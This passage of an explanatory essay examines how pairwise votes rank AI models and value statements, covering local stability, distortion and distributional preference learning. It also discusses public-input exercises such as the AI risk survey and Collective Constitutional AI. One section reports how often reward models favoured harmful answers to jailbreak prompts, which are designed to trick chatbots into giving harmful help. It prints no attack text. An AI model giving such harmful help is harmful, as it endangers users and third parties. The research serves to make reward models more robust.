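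Choices between three options test Luce's axiom directly. The organiser shows A and B with C to half the voters and with D to the other half, then compares the odds of A over B in the two groups. If C were a perfect copy of B and the options were otherwise evenly matched, the odds would double, and about 160 votes for A or B in each group would show this clearly. Bakshi and colleagues found a 10 per cent change with AI judges, and showing a change of that size equally clearly would take about 8,000 such votes in each group. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that three-way choices can also show which options the same people tend to value, whereas pairwise totals cannot.

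## Looking for disagreement that the ranking hides

Suppose that in every contest in a survey, 40 per cent of voters are on the losing side. The totals don't show whether the same people lose each time. If they do, a large group disagrees with the whole ranking. If the losers vary, most people win some contests and lose others, and the ranking may suit nearly everyone fairly well.

### Two publics with the same totals

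Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate the problem with six AI models, a to f, and two publics. In the split public, 60 per cent of people rank the models alphabetically and the other 40 per cent rank them in reverse order. The mixed public has ten groups of equal size, each with its own ranking.

| Public | Share of voters | Rankings, best model first |
|---|---|---|
| Split | 60% | abcdef |
| Split | 40% | fedcba |
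| Mixed | 10% each | abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |

In both publics, all 15 pairs split 60 to 40 in favour of whichever model comes first alphabetically. The average win rates are therefore identical, falling in steps of four percentage points from 60% for a to 40% for f. Bradley–Terry scores, Copeland counts and maximal lotteries depend only on the result for each pair, so they can't distinguish the two publics either.

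The difference matters to someone who tries the top three models and keeps the best. In the mixed public, a is the favourite of 50 per cent of people, b of 30 per cent and c of 20 per cent, so everyone finds their favourite. In the split public, 40 per cent of people try the three models they like least. Replacing c with f would give both groups in the split public their favourite, but in the mixed public it would replace the favourite of 20 per cent of people with a model that everyone ranks fourth. No choice of three models is best for both publics, and the totals don't show which public the organiser has.

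### Testing whether a large group is left out

Haghtalab and colleagues use a test called local stability. The top *k* options pass if, for every option outside them,

share of voters who prefer it to all of the top *k* ≤ 1/*k*.

The idea is that a third of the voters, if they agree, have a fair claim to one of three places. A ranking passes if its top *k* options pass for every *k*. In the split public, 40 per cent of people prefer f to each of a, b and c. That is below the 50 per cent limit for the top two options but above the 33 per cent limit for the top three, so the alphabetical ranking fails. A ranking that began with a and f would pass. The test can't settle which option should come first, because the limit for *k* = 1 is 100 per cent.

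To see whether real rankings fail, the researchers used a public set of LMArena votes. Their own ranking methods choose each voter's next pair based on earlier votes, so they couldn't run those methods on this dataset and simulated voters instead. They ranked the 20 highest-ranked models separately for each of the 20 largest categories of prompt, then treated each category as a bloc of voters whose personal rankings vary around the category's ranking.

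When the simulated voters stayed close to their category's ranking, the Bradley–Terry ranking failed at the top four and the top five. More than a quarter of voters preferred one excluded model to all of the top four, and more than a fifth preferred one to all of the top five. With more scatter, the ranking failed only at the top five, and with a great deal of scatter it passed at every *k*. Two methods that Haghtalab and colleagues designed passed at every *k* in all three conditions.

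The published rankings suggest that a March 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the failures. It came first in two categories that made up 30 per cent of the simulated voters, but sixth overall. A group of that size is large enough that its first choice should not be left out of the top four or five, but it can be left out of the top three, which fits the pattern of failures.

These voters probably lost little. The later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall, was second in the larger of the two categories. The second choice in the smaller category was the model that came second overall. The test counts how many people would rather have an excluded option, but it doesn't measure how much worse off they are without it. The blocs also represent kinds of prompt, so a real user who asks for both poems and computer code would belong to more than one.

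The new methods need more votes from each person than an arena usually gets. In one run, the first method used 39,080 simulated voters, who cast a median of 24 votes and a maximum of 95. The second used 74,150 voters, who cast a median of 5 votes and a maximum of 45. These numbers are feasible for a wiki survey like New York's, which averaged 22 responses per person, but more demanding in an arena, where people have to read two answers for each vote.

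The evidence for the methods comes mainly from the simulations, because the mathematical guarantees are weak. For a ranking, the first method guarantees only that the share of dissatisfied voters stays below roughly 64/*k*. A share can't exceed 100 per cent, so this guarantees nothing for the top 64 places. The second method has no comparable guarantee.

### When some people care much more than others

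Like the ranking, local stability uses the order of each person's preferences, not their strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would slightly prefer other content, but for the poorer students the information may decide whether they can afford college.

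The numbers below are invented. They give each policy's utility, or value, to each student on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Students | Share | Utility with grant information | Utility without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 80% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Lower income | 20% | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.48 |

If everyone votes for the policy they prefer, leaving the information out wins by 80 to 20, although including it has the higher average utility. The highest possible average utility divided by the winning policy's average utility is 0.6 / 0.48 = 1.25. The distortion of a voting rule is the largest value this ratio can take across all possible publics, so a distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always selects the option with the highest average utility.

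Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the distortion of several rules when voters sometimes waver. In their model, each voter follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities *u*, choosing option *x* over option *y* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)))),

where *β* is a positive number that measures how closely votes follow utilities. People with strong feelings waver less, so their votes have more effect on the total. If *β* is 5, the richer students vote to leave the information out only 62 per cent of the time, while the poorer ones vote to include it 99 per cent of the time. The overall vote is then almost exactly 50 to 50. This is fairer to the poorer students than 80 to 20, but an organiser who sees a tie still can't tell that one policy is much better on average. If *β* is 10, the richer students waver less and leaving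 the information out wins again, by about 58 to 42.

Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person votes once and the pool is large, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*)) / (1 − e^(−*β*)).

For *β* = 5 this is about 2.5, so even the best rule may choose an option with only 39 per cent of the best possible average utility. The proof constructs a public in which every contest is a tie. For example, a minority of 2.5 per cent could give one option a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while the majority gives that option 0 and all the others 0.01. The minority's option then has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other, but no rule can identify it from the votes.

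Maximal lotteries achieve this lowest possible distortion. The Borda count, which Bradley–Terry rankings follow under even sampling, does worse. When *β* is large, its distortion can reach about *β*, roughly twice the minimum. It never exceeds the square of the formula above, which is about 6.4 for *β* = 5. Gölz and colleagues add that if an arena shows some pairs much more often than others, there may be no limit on how far its top model falls short in average utility.

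These are worst cases, and nobody has measured utilities or *β* for real arena users. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, the Bradley–Terry order matches the order of average utilities if people's valuations scatter around each option's average in the same way for every option, and independently from one option to the next. The risk of a mismatch is greatest for options that matter a great deal to a few people and little to everyone else, such as grant information or wheelchair ramps. An organiser can often recognise these options before voting starts and directly ask the people they affect.

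It is also debatable whether a ranking should maximise average utility. Doing so requires a common scale for comparing one person's 0.6 with another's, which votes don't provide. Giving more weight to people who care more would help the poorer students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Asking voters how strongly they feel also gives them a reason to exaggerate. Counting every preference equally avoids these problems, and many people would consider it fair for that reason. But a high rank then can't show that an option does the most good.

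### Questions that pair totals cannot answer

Two options can have the same average utility but distribute it differently. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one AI answer gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, and a vote between them would split evenly. Someone who dislikes inequality would choose the first answer, for instance by multiplying utilities instead of adding them (2 × 2 = 4, but 3 × 1 = 3).

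Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, study how many votes per person it takes to measure this kind of inequality. They describe every option by a list of features, and every voter by the weight they put on each feature. A voter's utility for an option is the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching feature:

*u* = *θ*₁*φ*₁ + *θ*₂*φ*₂ + … + *θ*_d*φ*_d,

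where *θ* stands for the weights, *φ* for the features and *d* for their number. One vote per person is enough to estimate the average weights, if the organiser asks different people about many different pairs. The average weights are all that the organiser needs to find the option with the highest average utility.

One vote per person doesn't show how much the weights vary between people. Suppose half the voters have exactly the opposite weights to the other half. Votes on every pair then split 50-50, whatever the weights are. If the public is divided over religion, a religious answer delights one half and dismays the other, while an answer that avoids the subject may leave everyone indifferent. Both answers have an average utility of zero, so the vote totals can't show which one divides people.

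Ge and colleagues find that one vote per person can identify the option with the highest average utility, while Gölz and colleagues prove that it can't always. The results are compatible because Ge and colleagues assume that every voter's weights have the same overall size, which excludes the minority in Gölz and colleagues' proof, whose members care a hundred times as much as everyone else. Ge and colleagues also assume that an organiser can find a pair of options that differ in any chosen combination of features, which is more realistic for AI answers than for a city's fixed pool of proposals.

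Under these assumptions, two votes per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights. One vote per person is also enough if voters say whether their preference is strong. This requires "strong" to mean the same thing to everyone, which is doubtful in practice.

Pair totals also can't show which options appeal to the same people. Suppose a city proposes a football pitch, a basketball court and a quiet garden, and residents split evenly on every pair. Liking the pitch may have nothing to do with liking the court, or the same half of residents may want both and the other half neither. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that if valuations follow bell curves, infinitely many patterns of correlation fit the same pair totals for any pool of three or more options.

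Letting people choose the best of three solves this. If tastes for the three proposals are unrelated, each gets about a third of the choices. If the pitch and the court appeal to the same people, the garden gets nearly half and the other two share the rest. Three-way choices also distinguish the split public from the mixed one in the earlier example. The split public chooses f 40 per cent of the time when offered a, b and f, while the mixed public never does. Each person needs to answer only once, and the organiser doesn't have to know who answered.

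Even a single 50 to 50 result has several possible explanations. Half the voters may firmly prefer each option, everyone may waver, or everyone may be undecided and click at random because the site makes them choose. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. Their remedy for the first two is to ask some people the same question twice and use the equation

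lasting disagreement = 2 × (*D* between people − *D* within a person),

where *D* is the chance that two answers differ. In an even vote, answers from two different people differ half the time. If one person's two answers also differ half the time, there is no lasting disagreement. If they differ 24 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example based on choices between kidney patients, lasting disagreement is 2 × (0.50 − 0.24) = 0.52, where 1 would mean two camps that never waver.

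The site can't find out how many people are undecided unless it lets some voters say so. Saravanan and colleagues tested their equations only on artificial data, and they assume that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. People who remember their first answer and repeat it would make the disagreement look more permanent than it is.

### Getting more from each voter

The most direct way to find hidden groups is to link each person's votes. In the split public, everyone who prefers a to b also prefers c to d, while in the mixed public only half of them do. A few dozen people who voted on both pairs would be enough to tell the two publics apart.

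All Our Ideas already records which votes belong to the same session, but its pools are usually too large for this comparison. New York's 36,046 pairs can be combined two at a time in about 650 million ways. The votes could cover at most a tiny fraction of these, so the organiser would need to concentrate on a few options.

The final round proposed earlier, with 4,500 votes on the 45 pairs among the top ten ideas, could serve this purpose. If 300 people cast 15 votes each, about 32 people would vote on both of any given two pairs. If 100 people each voted on all 45 pairs, the organiser would have every person's complete set of choices from the same number of votes, and could check local stability directly. But 100 people represent a city less precisely than 300, and people willing to answer 45 questions may be unusual.

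A site may be able to learn something about how strongly voters feel without asking them more questions. Halpern and colleagues note that the time people take to choose can indicate how strongly they prefer one option. A site can easily record this time, but a slow answer may also mean that the text was long or the voter was interrupted.

### Separate rankings for different groups

If an organiser knows voters' ages, incomes or neighbourhoods, it can rank the options separately for each group. This would expose the problem with the grant information, because the richer and poorer students would rank the two policies in opposite orders.

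This works only if the organiser records the characteristic that divides people. Suppose the split public has equal numbers of people under 40 and people aged 40 or over, and the alphabetical bloc makes up 65 per cent of the younger group and 55 per cent of the older one. Ranked separately, both groups would put the models in order from a to f and would appear to agree, although a large minority in each would hold exactly the opposite view.

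Dividing the votes also makes each ranking less precise. A group that cast a fifth of New York's votes would provide only about 40 votes per idea, so its win rates would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points. An organiser who compares many small groups will find some large differences by chance. Detailed questions may also discourage people from taking part, especially those who don't want to reveal their income or religion.

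A computer can look for groups without knowing which votes came from the same person, but the result may be arbitrary. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of scoring models whose combined choices match the public's vote in each pair. In the example with six models, two opposed blocs would match the vote totals perfectly, but so would ten groups with different rankings. A method that favours a small number of groups would probably report two blocs even if the public were mixed. Linking each person's votes would provide some evidence for choosing between these explanations.

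How useful separate rankings are depends on what the organiser has to decide. An AI company can train models for different groups, or let users choose between several answers. Halpern and colleagues warn that adapting a model to each user may reinforce that person's views and narrow the information they see. A city usually has to adopt one plan for everybody. Separate rankings can show it who would be unhappy, but not whose preference should prevail.

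### Estimating a spread for each option

When the votes are anonymous and nobody can collect more, an organiser can still look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of values for each option instead of a single score. In the simpler of their two versions, each option has an average *μ* and a spread *σ*, and the chance that option *a* beats option *b* is

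Φ((*μₐ* − *μ_b*) / √(*σₐ*² + *σ_b*²)).

Thurstone used this formula for the offences he studied. An option with a large spread loses to weak opponents and beats strong ones more often than its average would suggest. This pattern shows up in the totals, so the method doesn't require records of who cast each vote. The other version estimates the probability of each value on a fixed list, which allows for distributions that aren't bell curves.

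To summarise a whole dataset, the researchers calculate

*r*² = variance of the averages / (variance of the averages + average of *σ*²).

A figure of 1 would mean that the options account for all the variation in value. Lower figures mean that something missing from the data, such as the voter's identity or instructions, accounts for more of it.

The researchers tested the method on the HH-RLHF dataset, where raters chose the more helpful and honest answer in half the pairs and the less harmful one in the other half. They trained programs on each half and on both halves together, without telling the programs which instruction applied to which vote.

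| Votes used | *r*², average and spread | *r*², list of values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, *r*² was clearly lowest when the votes followed conflicting instructions. But no fixed value indicates conflict, because 0.53 appears in the table both for mixed votes and for votes on harmlessness alone. An organiser would need a similar set of votes collected under a single instruction for comparison.

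The conflict also affected how reward models scored answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The researchers collected pairs of such answers. A standard reward model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 per cent of pairs, and one trained on harmlessness alone did so in 3.7 per cent. But the harmlessness model matched raters' judgments of helpfulness only 49.5 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. A standard model trained on all the votes scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1 per cent of pairs.

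Estimating a distribution did not by itself reduce how often the harmful answer won. It won in 30.5 and 32.1 per cent of pairs with the two versions, slightly more often than with the standard model. The researchers then scored each answer at the value it had only a 1 per cent chance of falling below, which penalises answers that are excellent by one standard and terrible by another. With this scoring, the harmful answer won in 20.3 per cent of pairs with the simpler version and 13.4 per cent with the other. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2 per cent with the standard model to 66.4 and 66.2 per cent.

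It may be sensible for a chatbot to avoid answers that some raters consider terrible. In a city survey, the same rule would rank every divisive proposal lower, including one that a minority badly needs. It would not lower the grant information, since its lowest utility in the example is 0.5, but it might lower a proposal for a homeless shelter.

A large spread can also come from individual voters who waver, because the method does not distinguish careless choices from differences between people. It would give the same results for the split and mixed publics, whose totals are identical. An organiser who finds a large spread should therefore follow up with repeated questions or three-way choices on those options, which takes far fewer votes than checking the whole pool.

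## Deciding whether the ranking is a public's judgment on values

In the first example of 100 voters, "refuse any request that could hurt someone" (A) beat "tell the truth" (B) by 55 votes to 45. Perhaps the voters were all trying to answer the same question, and 45 of them got it wrong. Or perhaps they want different things from an AI model, and the vote settles whose wishes prevail. These readings need different evidence, so an organiser should decide which one applies before calling a ranking a public's judgment.

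### A measurement or a settlement

Condorcet took the first view in 1785. He imagined voters who are each more likely to be right than wrong and who make their mistakes independently. A majority of such voters is more reliable than any one of them. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority of 101 voters is right about 98 per cent of the time.

In *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), Peyton Young worked out how this idea applies to three or more options. Suppose a true ranking exists and each vote on a pair agrees with it with probability *p*, which is above one half. If *k* of the 100 voters' 300 votes agree with a proposed ranking, the probability of seeing those votes is

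*p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(300 − *k*).

The ranking most likely to be true is therefore the one that matches the most votes. With "explain things simply" as C, the order A, B, C matches 210 votes and B, A, C matches 200. If *p* is 0.7, these votes are about 4,800 times as probable under the first order as under the second.

Young also showed that when *p* is barely above one half, the Borda winner is the single option most likely to be best. In this example, B is most likely to be best if *p* is below about 0.512. So even if everyone is looking for the same truth, the choice of scoring rule depends on how reliable the organiser thinks the voters are.

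But the example's votes don't fit the model well. People who are right 70 per cent of the time on every pair would almost never choose B over C unanimously, and 45 people making independent mistakes would not all rank the principles B, C, A. An organiser who links each person's votes can look for blocs like this one. A bloc is evidence against independent mistakes, but its members could share a mistake, for example because they all read the same false story.

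AI developers often take the first reading without saying so. Halpern and colleagues describe the usual training methods as treating voters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common answer. This approach has worked well on tasks where people mostly agree.

On the second reading, there is no correct answer for the score to approach. More votes make the count more precise, but the organiser also has to ask whether the procedure was fair. Fairness affects who should vote, because badly informed voters make a measurement worse but have as much right as anyone to take part in a decision that will bind them.

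The economist Amartya Sen drew a related distinction in *Social Choice Theory: A Re-Examination* (1977) between combining people's interests and combining their judgments about what is good for society. Combining interests requires knowing how much each person would gain or lose. A count of votes leaves this out, so two of three people dividing a cake can vote to take the third's share. When we combine judgments, we need to know how much each person understands about the question, and what they stand to gain doesn't matter.

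Values fit neither description easily. A voter who thinks an AI model should tell the truth even when it hurts isn't reporting an interest, since she may expect to be one of the people it hurts. If she loses the vote, compensating her would not address her objection. Her vote also differs from a juror's, because there is no agreed answer to check it against, so nobody can estimate *p*. And she is not a neutral observer, because she will live with whatever the model does.

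An organiser can still split the question into parts. Whether a rule would reduce fraud is partly a matter of fact, so better-informed voters will probably judge it more accurately. Deciding who should bear the cost of the rule is closer to reaching a settlement between competing interests, so everyone who might bear it should have a vote.

### Whether the method decides the result

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that a vote's result shows only what a particular method produced on a particular occasion and cannot reveal a popular will. Reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots, and Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options satisfies all of a short list of conditions that most people would accept. Politicians can also introduce new options or change the order of votes,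 and voters can misreport their preferences. Riker thought that outsiders could rarely tell when this had happened.

Riker still valued elections because they let citizens remove officials. That defence doesn't apply to a wiki survey, which can't remove anyone from office. If its ranking expresses no collective view, the survey is mainly useful as a source of ideas.

In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie re-examined the historical votes that Riker had presented as majority cycles or successful manipulation, such as those in Congress before the American Civil War, and argued that nearly all of Riker's interpretations were mistaken. He also argued that people's real preferences are similar enough that reasonable voting rules usually choose the same winner.

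Mackie's reply is convincing for the elections and legislatures he studied, but parties in those settings reduce the choice to a few options and give voters a common way to compare them. A pool of 285 statements on education has no such structure. The first example of 100 voters also shows that two rules can disagree even without a cycle, manipulation or error. In New York's and the OECD's surveys, the simple scores and the model's scores agreed closely, but both are averages over opponents, so their agreement is little evidence about rules that count majorities.

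An organiser can test whether Riker's first argument applies to a particular ranking. If people have voted directly on every pair of the leading options, a computer can apply several voting rules to those votes in seconds. If one option leads under all of them, its place doesn't depend on which of those rules is used. If the leader changes from rule to rule, the organiser should publish the different results and explain the choice between them.

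His argument about control of the options applies under every scoring rule. Moderators of the AI risk survey removed the statement that people should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", so it would be missing from the ranking whichever rule was used.

### Whether separate answers make a public opinion

In *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948), the sociologist Herbert Blumer objected to counting itself. He argued that opinion forms as groups with unequal power argue with and influence one another. An official deciding on a bus lane, for example, hears from shopkeepers, drivers' unions, a cycling club and councillors, and has to judge how much support each can bring. A poll counts separate individuals equally, so Blumer thought it measured something that rarely operates in public life. He accepted that polls could predict elections, because elections count separate individuals too.

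Wiki surveys allow a little of the interaction Blumer had in mind, since people can write statements for others to vote on. But participants can't reply to objections or form alliances. New Yorkers voting on congestion pricing saw two competing statements, with no argument for either.

But Blumer was describing how influence works, and unequal influence is a poor standard for how it should work. The political scientist Sidney Verba argued in 1996 that surveys are valuable because they give every citizen an equal voice, while letters, donations and lobbying favour people with money and time. A ranking can therefore be a useful check on what officials hear from organised groups, but it is a weak guide to which policy would survive a public argument.

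Philip Converse raised a different doubt in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Researchers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. The answers fitted a model in which a minority held firm opinions and everyone else answered at random. Converse concluded that many people answer questions even when they have no settled view.

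Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions explained much of this instability, and that people's underlying opinions were fairly stable. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro added that random answers cancel out across a large group, so public opinion can be steady and sensible even if many individuals' opinions are not.

Random votes tend to cancel out, so they preserve the direction of a result but shrink its margin. Suppose a fifth of voters have a firm view and favour X over Y by 70 to 30, while the rest click at random. X wins with 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50 = 54 per cent. A public in which everybody has a firm view and 54 per cent favour X would produce the same figure. The organiser could call the first result the judgment of the voters with a firm view, but not of the public as a whole.

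There is some evidence of this instability in opinions about AI. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the work of ten teams that the company paid to design ways for the public to guide AI. Many of the teams found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day. OpenAI concluded that a process for collecting public input should be thorough enough to find people's more fundamental values, and should either recur or be sensitive enough to detect real changes in opinion.

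### Reasons first, or votes from more people

Deliberative democrats think people should hear evidence and one another's reasons before they vote. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) argues for a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Members of such assemblies usually spend several days learning about a subject and discussing it.

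The AI risk survey gives a small example of what discussion can add. After the vote, six participants met OpenAI in a roundtable. One learned that chatbots don't generally learn from conversations with users, so he could not "teach" his chatbot as he had assumed. Another feared that chatbots would make people lose the ability to think critically, just as satellite navigation had stopped them from memorising routes. The vote could not have corrected the first participant's mistake or recorded the second's reason for concern.

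However, six people can't represent a country, and these six were among the first to volunteer. Larger assemblies can select members by lottery, but most people turn down the invitation and each place is expensive. Members also become less like the rest of the public as they learn more. An assembly's verdict is therefore evidence of what the public might conclude under good conditions, which may differ from what most people think today.

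Supporters of quick votes emphasise how many people can take part and how easily they can raise new concerns. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the AI risk survey as a fast way for the public to produce a "defensible ranking". A thousand people took part, compared with six at the roundtable, and they added 44 statements of their own. A city could also afford to repeat this kind of vote every year, which would help it track changes in opinion.

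These advantages matter most early in a decision, when the main risk is that officials will overlook something. A quick vote can bring "plug docked ships into the electricity grid" to their attention even if few voters know what it would cost. Later, when officials choose between two expensive policies, informed opinion becomes more important. A city could use a wiki survey to draw up a shortlist, ask an assembly to examine it, and then give a fresh sample of residents the assembly's main arguments and let them vote. If the fresh sample agrees with the assembly, the city has some evidence that the verdict doesn't depend on which residents served on the assembly.

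### Preferences, values and the choice of a rule

Some critics think votes record the wrong thing, and better information would not satisfy them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), dispute the assumption that preferences adequately represent what people value. They argue that people work out preferences from their values and reasons, sometimes without a common scale for comparing them. A preference for X over Y leaves out those reasons. They propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should be able to agree on those standards.

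A patient with a cold may prefer a doctor who prescribes antibiotics, and that doctor might win a vote between two. The same patient may also believe that doctors should prescribe only what works. That belief is about the standard for a good doctor, and it is a better guide to how doctors should behave than the preference is. Arena votes on answers are more like the patient's preference. Votes in a wiki survey on statements such as "tell the truth" are closer to the patient's belief, though a voter may still choose a statement because it is well written.

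When people disagree, someone still has to decide which standards to adopt, and appealing to what everyone could agree on doesn't settle the matter. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, starts from this difficulty. Anyone who combines conflicting feedback is applying some rule, even if they think of it as ordinary statistics. Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule deliberately, using social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences or judgments into collective decisions. That includes deciding whose feedback to collect and in what form.

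A developer could follow both proposals by asking people to judge standards for an AI model instead of single answers, and then combining the judgments by a published rule with known weaknesses. The developer would also need evidence about voters' reasons, because the theory can show that a rule ignores near-copies or always elects a majority winner, but not that the votes expressed values.

### What the AI risk survey's votes support

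The Collective Intelligence Project drew four main conclusions from its survey: people want regulation, they care more about good governance than about specific risks, they want to avoid relying too much on technology nobody understands, and they worry about misuse. These conclusions describe what people want or fear, but the votes show only how often respondents chose each of 136 statements over the others.

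The first conclusion has the most striking numbers. "Sufficient regulations" scored 66 and getting rid of regulations scored 20, meaning that they would beat a typical statement in the pool 66 and 20 per cent of the time. If one score per statement describes the votes well, sufficient regulations would beat getting rid of regulations about 89 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that most of these respondents would choose sufficient regulation over none.

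It is weaker evidence that they want regulation in any stronger sense. "Sufficient" means as much as the purpose requires, so someone who thinks very little regulation is required can also vote for it. The statement that AI should be regulated like nuclear weapons scored only 35. The survey's unfinished sentence was also limited to making AI safe for the public. Someone who opposes regulation because it slows useful inventions might still agree that abolishing regulation would not make AI safer, and so vote against the deregulation statement.

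Poor wording may have lowered the scores at the bottom too. The lowest statement, "Get rid of regulations", doesn't complete the sentence grammatically, and neither does the second-lowest, which begins "I think they should be free to speak". The project cites both as evidence that people "categorically reject" a Wild West, but the lowest statement still won about one contest in five, which is hard to call a categorical rejection.

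The balance of the pool of statements also matters. The project classed 32 statements as about governance and only three as warnings against too much of it, so people sceptical of regulation had few statements to vote for. A more careful argument for their side, such as that strict rules protect large companies from competition, might have done much better than a call to let AI "run wild".

The large number of governance statements could affect the results in two opposite ways. Contests within a category always average 50, which pulls a large category's average towards the middle. If each category's statements won 60 per cent of their contests against the rest of the pool, the 32 governance statements would average

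(31 × 50 + 104 × 60) / 135 ≈ 57.7,

while a category of five would average 59.7. The project was therefore right to find it notable that such a large category had the third-highest average. But a large category also has more chances to produce a statement near the top. If scores in every category followed the same bell curve, the best of 32 would typically be about 2.1 standard deviations above the average, and the best of three only about 0.8. The high rank of one statement about regulation is therefore weaker evidence than the category's average.

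The conclusion about governance and specific risks relies on these category averages. Oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every category of risk. But the statement counts for the 15 categories add up to 166, and the pool had only 136 statements, so some probably belonged to more than one category.

Respondents were also comparing general safeguards with particular dangers. Someone very worried about fraud can reasonably vote for better oversight without caring less about fraud, because oversight should reduce fraud along with other problems. The votes suggest that respondents preferred broad measures to narrow ones. Halpern and colleagues mention an old criticism of the Borda count that may apply here, that bland options with wide appeal can outrank distinctive ones that people either love or hate.

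Overreliance has the weakest support of the four. The top statement combined it with public understanding of AI, and the understanding category came second. The category closest to overreliance, about effects on critical thinking and other mental abilities, came twelfth of 15. Much of the project's writing about overreliance comes from the six people at the roundtable. The survey's votes don't show that their concerns are widespread, though they may be.

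The votes support the conclusion about misuse fairly well if it is read as a comparison with other categories of specific risk. Misuse had the highest average of these categories, and it contained 19 statements, so one favorably worded statement can't explain the result. Individual ranks within the category are much less reliable. A statement about not spreading misinformation came eighth, while a very similar one about disinformation came thirty-fifth.

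### What a committed audience owes the public

OpenAI, which the project called a "committed audience", had agreed to take part in the roundtable and to consider and respond to the results. It did all of this, but it had not promised to adopt any recommendation, explain a refusal or act by a particular date.

The project made six recommendations, including that companies share data on how people use their models and show that they enforce their own usage policies. In its published two-paragraph response, OpenAI expressed general support for the recommendations but did not answer them one by one. Apart from the point about evaluating overreliance, the response mostly lists work the company was already doing.

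Participants may have expected more influence, because the organisers told them at recruitment that the process would inform decisions at leading AI companies. Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* states that the results "will be used to inform model evaluations and release criteria", as well as standards and regulation. This is a weak promise, since a company can meet it by reading the report.

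OpenAI's role affects whether the exercise was a public decision or a form of market research, but not whether the scores are accurate. A company could easily make a stronger commitment by promising to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with reasons, within six months. Participants would then know before voting what their votes could change.

### Agreeing and disagreeing with principles

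In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried another format to produce a "constitution", a list of principles that a computer uses to train an AI model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the team debated using All Our Ideas until the launch and built a prototype, but chose Polis, a site where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time.

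In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 American adults cast 38,252 votes on principles and could add their own. The sample matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI. After moderation, 275 principles remained. A program then grouped people with similar votes and identified two opinion groups.

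Each statement's score was the product of its agreement rates in the groups, and the cutoff was 0.723. Suppose a large group makes up 70 per cent of participants, and 95 per cent of it agrees with a statement, as does 70 per cent of a small group. Overall agreement is 87.5 per cent, but the score is 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, so the statement misses the cutoff. A statement with equal agreement in both groups needed about 85 per cent in each to pass.

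The researchers chose the cutoff only so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as the one Anthropic's staff had written. Scores also depend on how many groups the program finds. With four groups, 85 per cent agreement in each would give a score of only 0.52.

Unlike a pairwise ranking, this method can support the claim that large majorities in both opinion groups accepted a principle. It also exposed a division between the groups. They disagreed about a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, so neither passed. In a ranking, both statements might have finished near the middle.

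But people could agree with as many principles as they liked, and half of all statements scored at least 0.70. The constitution has no rule for which principle should prevail when two conflict. Under it, answers should be as objective as possible and also as friendly as possible, but a user with a bad business plan may not be able to get both. A pairwise vote between those two principles would at least show which one people put first.

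### Ranking answers and explaining the choice

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a third format, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several requests and explained their choices. OpenAI was gathering opinions relevant to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, but participants did not vote on the Spec itself. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

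The 80 per cent is hard to interpret because OpenAI had already trained that model on human preferences. That training may be part of why the model agreed with participants, whatever the Spec contained, and OpenAI acknowledges this influence. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI used them to draft changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI also notes that participants judged answers in isolation. For example, someone could approve of an erotic story without considering how a rule allowing it would affect children.

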